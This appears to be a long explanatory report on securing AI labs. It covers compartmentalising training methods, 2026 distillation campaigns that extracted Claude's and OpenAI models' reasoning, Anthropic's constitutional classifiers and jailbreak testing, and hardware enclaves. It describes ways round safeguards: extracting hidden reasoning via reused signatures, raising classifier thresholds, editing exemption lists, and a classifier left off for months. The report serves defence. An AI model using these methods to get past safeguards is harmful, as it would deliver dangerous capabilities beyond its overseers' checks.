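The six attack vectors that were not in the 2024 report on weights mostly involve watching and listening. They are surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, looking over shoulders, drawing out insights in conversation, the risk from former employees, and data poisoning as a means of theft. A glimpse of a screen may be enough for someone who wants an insight, whereas someone who wants the weights might only be able to use it to plan the next step of an attack.

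The experts judged that even amateurs could use several attack vectors, including exposed credentials, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender has made a mistake. The experts worried most about staff who reveal too much information.

For each vector and class of attacker, the experts judged whether an attack was feasible, yes or no, and RAND combined their answers into these ratings from 1 to 5. A high rating means that most of the experts thought an attack feasible, not that it would usually succeed.

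### Keeping the whole recipe in few hands

A laboratory cannot secure an insight in one place, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their main defence. This means dividing information, people and computer systems so that each team sees what it needs and very few people see everything. A thief then has fewer people and machines from which to get a complete insight.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose 300 employees know a complete training recipe and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 26 percent. If only 15 people know the complete recipe, the chance falls to about 1.5 percent. The other 285 can still leak the parts they know, but a part is worth less than the whole recipe. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a competent spy would find out who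 the 15 were and concentrate on them.

Tighter compartments might have reduced the loss in Ding's case. The stolen documents covered two families of chips, the software that connects them and a network card, and one engineer may not have needed detailed documents on all of them. The Justice Department's account does not cover what his job required, so outsiders cannot tell how much Google could have withheld without hindering his work.

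The report divides protection into five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Like the levels for weights, they match RAND's five classes of attacker and are cumulative.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Good industry practice, with the first steps towards compartmentalisation |
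| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal classification, an insider-threat programme, separated networks and checks on suppliers |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | State operations, including top priorities at ISL5 | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, divided supply chains, and limits on remote work, travel and communication |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think ISL1 and ISL2 should cause little disruption, and that a company could reach ISL3 and still work much like a normal company. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how the company works and might require government help. Buildings and vetting programmes take years to set up, so a laboratory that expects to need them should begin planning early.

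### What compartments cost research

AI research depends on people comparing results. If a model suddenly starts learning more slowly, the cause could be the data, the network design or the software that connects the chips. An engineer who can see all three might find the cause in an afternoon. If three teams each see only one, they have to exchange carefully limited questions, and two of them may repeat an experiment that the third has already done.

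Protecting training methods is also more burdensome than protecting weights, because few employees need to open the weights, while many researchers have to know a method to improve it. At ISL4 the company might have to tell these researchers not to discuss their work from home or at a conference. Some would probably leave and take their knowledge of the methods with them.

Internal AI tools make the division harder to maintain. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show one team's restricted work to another team that asks a related question. The assistant therefore needs to have only the permissions of the person using it. But it is useful partly because it can read the whole codebase, so this restriction will also slow people down.

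People disagree strongly about whether society benefits from this secrecy. Sharing a method that improves medical reasoning has very different consequences from sharing one that makes weapons easier to develop. Most methods improve AI in general, and people dispute whether to spread or control them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side, which makes sense for a technical framework. But a laboratory has commercial reasons to keep a method secret even when sharing it would do more good than harm.

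A laboratory that wants to protect a method also has to protect the models trained with it because, as RAND notes, weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Finding the width through OpenAI's API took hundreds of dollars and millions of requests, but anyone with the weight file can read it from the length of one side of a matrix and learn much more of the design from the sizes of the other matrices. The file contains less information about how the laboratory cleaned its data, and none about the experiments that failed. RAND therefore treats an appropriate level of weight security as the starting point and adds the measures for protecting insights to it. Strictly limiting which researchers can see which work is of limited use if the finished model is on a poorly guarded server.

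## The distillation campaigns of 2026: copying a finished model through its answers

Finding just the width of one of OpenAI's models could take millions of requests. An attacker who instead sends millions of ordinary questions can use the answers to train another model to behave like the original, which is called distillation. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a very large scale without accessing the weight files.

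### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of another model, called the teacher. The distiller picks an area where the student is weak, such as repairing software, sends prompts in that area to the teacher's API, and saves the answers. The distiller can discard bad answers, for example by running the code and keeping only what passes its tests. The student is then fine-tuned to predict the saved answers token by token, as Alpaca was in 2023 with answers from an OpenAI model.

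A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics. Distillers can also have the teacher write thousands of new tasks for the student to practise on.

None of the teacher's weights pass through the API. The student keeps its own architecture and weights, and learns to answer similar questions in a similar way. It can pick up the teacher's style, its way of breaking tasks into steps, and real skill in the areas the prompts covered. It does not get the teacher's classifiers, and the distiller can leave refusals out of the training set.

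Distillers especially want the teacher's reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. If the teacher is asked to find a bug in a long program, its answer may only name the faulty line, which teaches the student little about other programs. The reasoning shows where the teacher looked, which explanations it ruled out and which test confirmed the cause, so the student can learn to work through other programs the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

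Compared with stealing finished weights, distillation gives only a rough copy and requires the means to train a model, but it needs no break-in.

### The companies Anthropic and OpenAI named

OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February. OpenAI said it had found "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). A Reuters report in The News, a Pakistani newspaper, adds that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests.

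Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools, while DeepSeek focused on general reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

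Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that open accounts in bulk and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

In June, Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By 10 September it had named seven Chinese laboratories. The table gives the counts from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), along with daily averages calculated from them, because the periods they cover differ so much.

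| Company | Exchanges counted | Average per day | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | 250,000 | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Reasoning, grading, cyber skills |
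| Xiaomi | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Better versions of its own users' coding sessions |

These figures are higher than the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure.

Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. They also saved exchanges for training. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was likely affiliated with China's army, uploaded camera footage of a person under surveillance for Moonshot's Kimi to analyse. The footage ended up with Anthropic, an American company.

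Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence. For the February cases, it compared IP addresses and request metadata, which led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. This evidence is fairly specific, but the records are private and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Shared proxies also make attribution harder, since some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

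OpenAI has disclosed less. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which it published on 30 September, describes attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of this activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

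### Washington's accusations and Beijing's reply

The White House addressed the issue in an April memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he singled out China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns. He argued that these actors could release products that appear to match American ones on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and could deliberately remove the security protections. His claim covers only select benchmarks, so the copies could still be worse at everything else. In written testimony to the House committee that month, Yusuf Mahmood noted that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

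In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further, describing distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and saying the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Some of the detail is hard to accept as written. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, so GPT-5 could only have contributed to later versions.

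China rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The accused companies have said little. Neither DeepSeek in February nor Z.ai in October immediately answered Reuters' questions.

### How much of rivals' progress comes from copying

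The exchange counts measure how much text the laboratories collected, not how much it improved their models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an analysis of the February accusations, treats the size of that improvement as the core question. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, even in dangerous areas that the exchanges barely mentioned, but its September report gives no figures.

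OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes an experiment that tested how much cyber capability a student model gained from different kinds of teacher output. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. Some students learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer normally sees, while others got the teacher's exact reasoning. The training tasks covered coding and defensive security.

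After fine-tuning, the students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better than those trained on summaries. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), once the students had also been given some reinforcement learning, the exact reasoning gave an advantage only at the largest computing budget tested. With less computing, the students trained on summaries did better.

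So hidden reasoning has some value, but its advantage over visible answers is fairly fragile. The experiment did not measure how much visible answers help compared with having no teacher at all, and without that measurement nobody can say how much of a model like Kimi K3 came from Claude. It was also an internal study by a company that wants to justify hiding the reasoning.

The laboratories kept replacing banned accounts and developing new ways around the defences, which suggests that they found the data useful. Zhipu's campaign for cyber skills came shortly before its GLM-5.3 model, which a US government centre assessed as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. But Zhipu also built its own hacking exercises from public data, and the assessment does not separate their effect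 from that of the distilled data.

Kimi K3 is evidence against the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Moonshot reports that K3 beat Fable 5 at one kind of programming task, which a model that only imitated Fable 5 would be unlikely to do. Moonshot must have added something else, though it may have been answers from other models. On this evidence, distillation probably saves a competent laboratory time and money in post-training, but the agencies' stronger claim remains unproven.

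### The accusers' own training data

Distillation is an ordinary technique, as Anthropic acknowledges, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Tom's Hardware adds that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic arguably trained their models on illicitly obtained material too, including pirated books and scraped articles. It also cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. That comparison is imperfect because Moonshot had published K2.5 openly.

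The objection is a good answer to the complaint that Chinese laboratories learned from other people's work without permission. It does not excuse using stolen credit cards and API keys, or sending customers' data to a foreign competitor without telling them. It also does not answer the safety argument, which is that the student can have the teacher's dangerous skills without its safeguards. But an open model with the same skills and no safeguards would be just as dangerous if its developer had trained it without a teacher, so the safety argument is a reason to worry about all such models.

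### Why encryption does not help

Encrypting a model's weights in storage and in memory, even on perfectly secure hardware, would not hinder distillation. The distiller works from the model's answers, which customers must be able to read, and never needs the weights.

Encrypting the reasoning has a related weakness. Claude returns a "thinking signature" instead of its raw reasoning. When the customer sends the signature back with the next message, Anthropic's API uses it to find the original reasoning so that Claude can continue from there. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had saved these signatures, opened new sessions and persuaded Claude to write out the reasoning in full. The operators of the July campaign against OpenAI also manipulated the model into reproducing its own reasoning, without breaking any encryption or reaching a database.

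### Checking accounts and spotting patterns

In February Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that distillers had exploited most. It can now also require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. There is little evidence that such checks work on their own. The counts for May to July were far higher than those from February, although better detection may explain part of the rise. A thief using a stolen API key also looks like a customer who has already passed the checks. Honest users may have to hand over identity documents, and those in unsupported countries may lose access.

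Limits on requests per account would hinder some distillers more than others. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it used them all, each account sent an average of five or six requests a day, fewer than many ordinary users send. A limit low enough to stop Moonshot would make the product useless for programmers, whose coding agents can send hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

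Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts probably indicate distillation. Distillers recover quickly from bans. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI also shares signs of these campaigns with other providers, and Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes a joint effort with Google and Anthropic. Sharing matters because a distiller can split its traffic between companies.

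Anthropic also runs classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning. It puts their false positive rate below 0.1 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even at that rate, many blocked requests can be legitimate when attacks are rare. If 1,000 of every million requests are attacks and the classifiers catch 950 of them, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would mean also blocking 999 legitimate requests, about half of all those blocked. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September to make repeated attempts expensive, so customers may also be charged for requests that were wrongly blocked.

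### Withholding the reasoning

The largest reported improvements come from protecting the reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that the company's new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. These methods include the classifiers, faster bans and limits on moving reasoning between conversations. New API accounts can no longer edit the messages that come before Claude's reasoning. Only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting reasoning.

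KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the estimate is Anthropic's own, covers only its own platform and counts reasoning tokens. Distillers can still collect final answers and summaries, which were sometimes the better training material in OpenAI's experiment. The figure would not include any campaign Anthropic missed, and distillers may have gone elsewhere. Zhipu had already switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model when Claude Fable's safeguards frustrated it. Anthropic also admits it does not know how long the new defences will hold.

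OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. These are large drops, but OpenAI designed both the defences and the test.

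Customers lose useful information when a company hides its model's reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that people pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them when an AI agent is working unsupervised, since the reasoning is often the first sign that the agent has gone wrong. Without it, an operator may learn of the problem only after the agent has deleted something. A summary helps, but it may omit the sentence that would have revealed the problem. Several developers have also had to rewrite software that edited earlier messages for legitimate reasons.

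### Spoiled answers and watermarks

The American agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data are less useful. They note that distillers already run quality checks to catch such countermeasures. A legitimate customer flagged by mistake would be worse off than one whose request was blocked, because they would not know that their answers had become less reliable.

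A provider could also watermark its model's answers by slightly favouring certain words, in a pattern too faint for readers to notice, and then look for that pattern in a rival's model. This might help prove copying afterwards but would not prevent it. Anthropic's September account of its defences does not list watermarks. Distillers who rewrite or translate answers before training, as some already do with reasoning, might also weaken the pattern. Watermarking should affect users little if the pattern does not change the quality of the answers.

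### Conversations for sale

All these defences act on requests as they reach the provider. By September 2026 distillers had found a way to get data without sending requests themselves. Some third-party applications and routing services that connect people to Claude log each conversation and sell it, often without the user's knowledge. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts for distillation. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which suggests that MiniMax wanted the conversations.

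Real users wrote these prompts for their own purposes, so the prompts do not repeat the same task thousands of times, and a detector has no suspicious pattern to find. The buyer cannot choose the questions, but it gets a wide range of realistic work, some of which contains other people's confidential data. A provider can forbid resellers to keep or sell logs and cut off those it catches, but it cannot recover transcripts that a reseller has already sold.

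## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: the models that guard the model

Anthropic uses some classifiers to catch distillers trying to extract Claude's reasoning. It uses others to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and has published two detailed papers on how it built and tested those. These classifiers are kept on the servers that run Claude, where an intruder could copy or alter them. The consequences would be different from those of stealing the main model.

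### Classifiers, probes, monitors and reward models

An input classifier reads a request before the main model answers it. An output classifier reads the answer as the main model generates it and can stop it partway. A probe reads the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token.

An ordinary language model prompted to look for misuse needs no special training, so the only new thing to steal is the prompt. Shah and colleagues point out that longer inputs make it slower and more expensive. They recommend combining several kinds of monitor, since an attack that gets past one may not get past another.

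Reward models are used earlier, during post-training. They never need to process customers' requests, so the developer can keep them off the machines that serve the public.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first system. Anthropic started from a constitution, a list of plain-English rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples would tend to block anything about chemistry.

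A helpful-only model, which does not refuse, then wrote requests on every topic in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some of them as jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. They added harmless material collected from contractors, then fine-tuned Claude models to tell harmful text from harmless text. They left some details out of the paper to keep the system secure.

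The output classifier assesses an answer while the main model is still writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. One high estimate is enough to end an answer, so as training went on, the team increasingly scored the classifier on its highest estimate up to that point in the answer. This discouraged false alarms early in an answer.

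For a later version, the team chose the threshold values that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms below set limits. For example, refusals in a collection of ordinary conversations could rise by no more than half a percentage point.

### Two systems, two kinds of test

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems in different ways. The first was a prototype, and Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Each tester tried to get answers to the same ten questions, for up to $15,000 per report, and a language model graded the answers against rubrics.

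The team estimates that the testers spent about 4,700 hours on this. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic, which made it far too strict for a real product.

For a more practical system, the team used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and allowed many more harmless topics. They tested it on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, using techniques held out of its training. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The system refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and required 23.7 percent more computation.

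The paid testers had not attacked this cheaper system, so its results are weaker evidence of how it would hold up against a patient attacker. Anthropic later ran a public challenge with another experimental version. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, and that four of them went on to answer all eight, spending an average of 50 hours each.

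### A probe that checks everything

In the older design, the output classifier could not recognise some disguised answers because it did not read the request as well. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to fix this and to reduce the compute the system needed. They replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. This worked better but took 50 percent more compute, so they added a first check that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

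In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. It computes a score z = w · a + b, where a is the list of activations, w is the list of learned weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function turns z into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not set off an alarm.

The paper estimates how much computation a probe would save on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, assuming the model has 46 layers and a width of 4,096. A probe that reads every layer would then have 188,416 weights and perform about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would perform about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

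The probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 5.5 percent of real traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system scored those exchanges as 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

The team had people attack each stage of the design with eight questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

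| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

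The cost saving is large and clear, with Anthropic putting the final system's overhead at roughly 1 percent of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The testers also faced different main models, and the team changed the questions and rewards along the way.

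Anthropic says refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The fall is only about a third when measured against the older design in the table, which refused 0.073 percent. An average can also hide problems in particular subjects. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" switched its writer from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model.

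The general design is now public. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Google DeepMind published a strikingly similar one the same month. A developer can still keep its own classifiers, thresholds and training data private.

### Who gains from a stolen classifier

Someone with a copy of a classifier can study it offline, where the developer cannot monitor them. This helps most if they can reach the main model only through its interface, because every request then has to get past the classifier. A thief who already has the main model's weights gains nothing from studying the classifier, because they can run the model without it, as the Miqu case showed.

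This makes a stolen classifier most useful to people with few resources. Opening an account requires neither the money nor the skill needed to steal a terabyte of weights and run them. A state that stole a classifier would learn something about the safeguard, and if somebody then published the classifier, everyone with an account could learn the same thing.

A probe is worth less when stolen by itself, because it needs activations from the particular model it was trained on, and a thief without the main weights can't produce them. In Anthropic's 2026 system, the probe supplies more than half of the combined score, so a thief with only the Haiku classifier could not reproduce the system's decisions. Cunningham and colleagues chose this design for its accuracy and low compute use, but it probably also makes stealing a single component less damaging.

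The exchange classifier poses a different problem because it began as a commercial model. Anthropic made the 2025 prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model it was guarding. Training for classification changes the weights, but much of the original model's ability may remain, and a thief with some computing power might be able to restore it. If a laboratory stores such a classifier less carefully than its products, a thief could therefore steal a version of a product. Starting from a smaller model limits the loss.

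The classifier's training data may be more dangerous than the classifier. To train it to recognize what to block, the team needs a helpful-only model to write answers about weapons that a public model would refuse to write. The team then adds jailbreaks, including ones that testers discovered. Some of the answers will be wrong, and an amateur may not be able to tell which, but the dataset still gathers in one place the material that the system is meant to withhold.

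A stolen reward model would mostly interest a competitor, who could give it pairs of answers to learn what the developer prefers, such as long answers over short ones or cautious answers over confident ones. The competitor could also train its own model to earn high scores from the reward model, which would save the cost of hiring raters. The benefit would fade as the competitor's model began to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If a developer scores answers with tests or written rubrics instead, the rubrics and task environments hold the same information.

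No theft of a production classifier or reward model seems to be publicly known, so these reasons to expect harm from one are not based on an actual case.

### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Tampering with a classifier requires little access. In the example with a combined score of 1.2, a threshold of 1 blocks the answer and a threshold of 2 lets it through. Someone who could raise the threshold would weaken the safeguard for every user without changing either model's weights. Shah and colleagues list easy adjustment of strictness as an advantage of probes, but an intruder with the right password could adjust them just as easily. Customers would not notice, because ordinary questions would get the same answers as before.

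An accident at Anthropic shows how long such a change can last. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of affected chats at 133 million. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the document that disclosed the gap, says the company had not noticed it earlier.

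The cause was reportedly a setting meant for internal testing. Turning off the blocking also turned off the records of what the classifier would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to look at. At the 0.05 percent rate measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5's public traffic, 133 million conversations would have produced about 66,500 flags. Contractors do different work from the public, but eleven months without any flags should still have looked odd.

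Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and reportedly found no misuse that gave anyone practical help. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low. Its February report had not treated the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In May 2025, the month the gap began, Anthropic had written that it expected its output classifiers to go down, and harmful requests to be answered as a result, only rarely.

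A few contractors on the same platforms got around the classifiers more deliberately. The Next Web reports that they exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Their route did not use the biological classifiers, so they avoided being blocked without having to alter one. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

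Tampering with a reward model would take longer to have any effect, because the developer would first have to train a model with it. The developer might then mistake the change in behaviour for an ordinary training problem.

Keeping classifiers secret matters less than keeping the finished weights secret, because a developer can replace a stolen classifier but cannot take back stolen weights, and whoever has the weights does not need the classifier. Shah and colleagues likewise choose to protect auxiliary classifiers but expect attacks on the finished weights first. Classifiers do need as much protection against tampering as the weights, because as long as the weights stay secure, the classifiers are one of the main safeguards preventing someone with a public account from using the model's most dangerous abilities.

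### Keeping the approved classifier running

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes strict controls on access to model weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. The company says its wider security programme also covers cloud infrastructure, other intellectual property and customer data, but it does not list classifiers separately. The same access controls would suit a classifier's weights, threshold, constitution and training data. Limits on outgoing data would add little protection for a probe because it is so small. At two bytes per weight, a probe for Gemma 3 27B would take up less than a megabyte.

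Signed hashes protect against changes, as they do for datasets and checkpoints, provided the serving software refuses to start when the files do not match. For a classifier, the signature has to cover the threshold and the rules for which requests to check, since changing either can disable the safeguard. It should also cover the list of exempt users. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain classifier actions for legitimate work that requires it, and anyone who could add a name to that list could bypass those actions without changing the classifier.

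A classifier with a valid signature may still fail to block harmful output. In the 2025 tests, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a mistake in the surrounding software, which let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. Developers therefore need to send known test requests through each product regularly and check what reaches the user. Anthropic says it tests its safeguards for consistency across products, but such tests cannot cover a platform missing from the list of those to be tested. An alarm for sharp drops in the number of flags would help with forgotten platforms, provided the developer records flags separately from the setting that controls blocking.

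If a classifier leaks, the developer can replace it fairly quickly. Anthropic reports that it can train a new one in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, though deployment may take days. To test this, the company divided about 16,000 prompts from its earlier testing by date, had a language model write variations on the older attacks, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11 to 0.53 percent.

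That experiment started from attacks the company had already recorded. After a leak, it might have no such records, because it can't log what people do with a copy elsewhere. Retraining on the same examples might also produce a classifier with many of the same weaknesses, so the developer would probably need to change the training data or the starting model. A quick replacement may also be worse for honest users. In Anthropic's experiment, false alarms on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. The company thought it could fix this by adding more harmless examples from advanced biology.

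## Encrypted processing: running and training models inside hardware enclaves

A laboratory can sign and encrypt the files of a classifier or a main model, and it can encrypt the network connection to protect the weights on their way to a server. But the server has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and they stay decrypted in its memory for as long as the model is in service, which may be months.

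Anyone with enough control over the server can copy the weights from its memory. If the developer rents its servers, this includes people it did not hire. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), other customers on the same machine and anyone who can touch the hardware. A developer that serves its model from 1,250 machines has this problem on every one. Encrypted processing, the last of the three layers of defence that Shah and colleagues propose, addresses this problem.

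The usual method is confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates part of a machine, called an enclave, so that even the operating system cannot read its memory. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish between the confidentiality, integrity and availability that such systems can offer. An enclave can keep weights confidential and reveal whether someone has altered the program that uses them. It can't keep the model available, because whoever runs the building can switch the machine off.

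### How NVIDIA extends an enclave to the GPU

A large model needs both an ordinary processor and accelerators, so the enclave has to cover both. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, from the Hopper generation onwards, have a confidential mode that blocks outside attempts to read the GPU's protected memory and encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU. The newer Blackwell servers also encrypt the links between GPUs.

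The GPU cannot directly access the virtual machine's private memory, so the processor encrypts each piece of data and places it in a shared staging area that outsiders may read. The GPU then copies the data from there and decrypts it. These extra steps cause most of the slowdown in running a model this way.

Model weights are probably unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, which matters if an attacker can get at the hardware. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, and Jain and colleagues write that the GPU blocks unauthorised reads but stores the weights unencrypted, because encrypting every read would be too slow. Both teams rely on a published security analysis of NVIDIA's design. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights are still encrypted in GPU memory, but they studied only speed and took the security as given.

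### From boot to answer in Anthropic's design

Two publications from June 2025 describe how a developer could serve a model inside an enclave. *Confidential Inference Systems*, by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out a general design. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* covers the version the company was building and describes the work as early.

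The software that serves a model is large and changes often, so nobody can check all of it thoroughly. Anthropic leaves most of it outside the trusted part of the system. A small program called the loader receives encrypted data, decrypts it, passes it to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. If the loader runs correctly, the weights should stay confidential whatever the rest of the software does.

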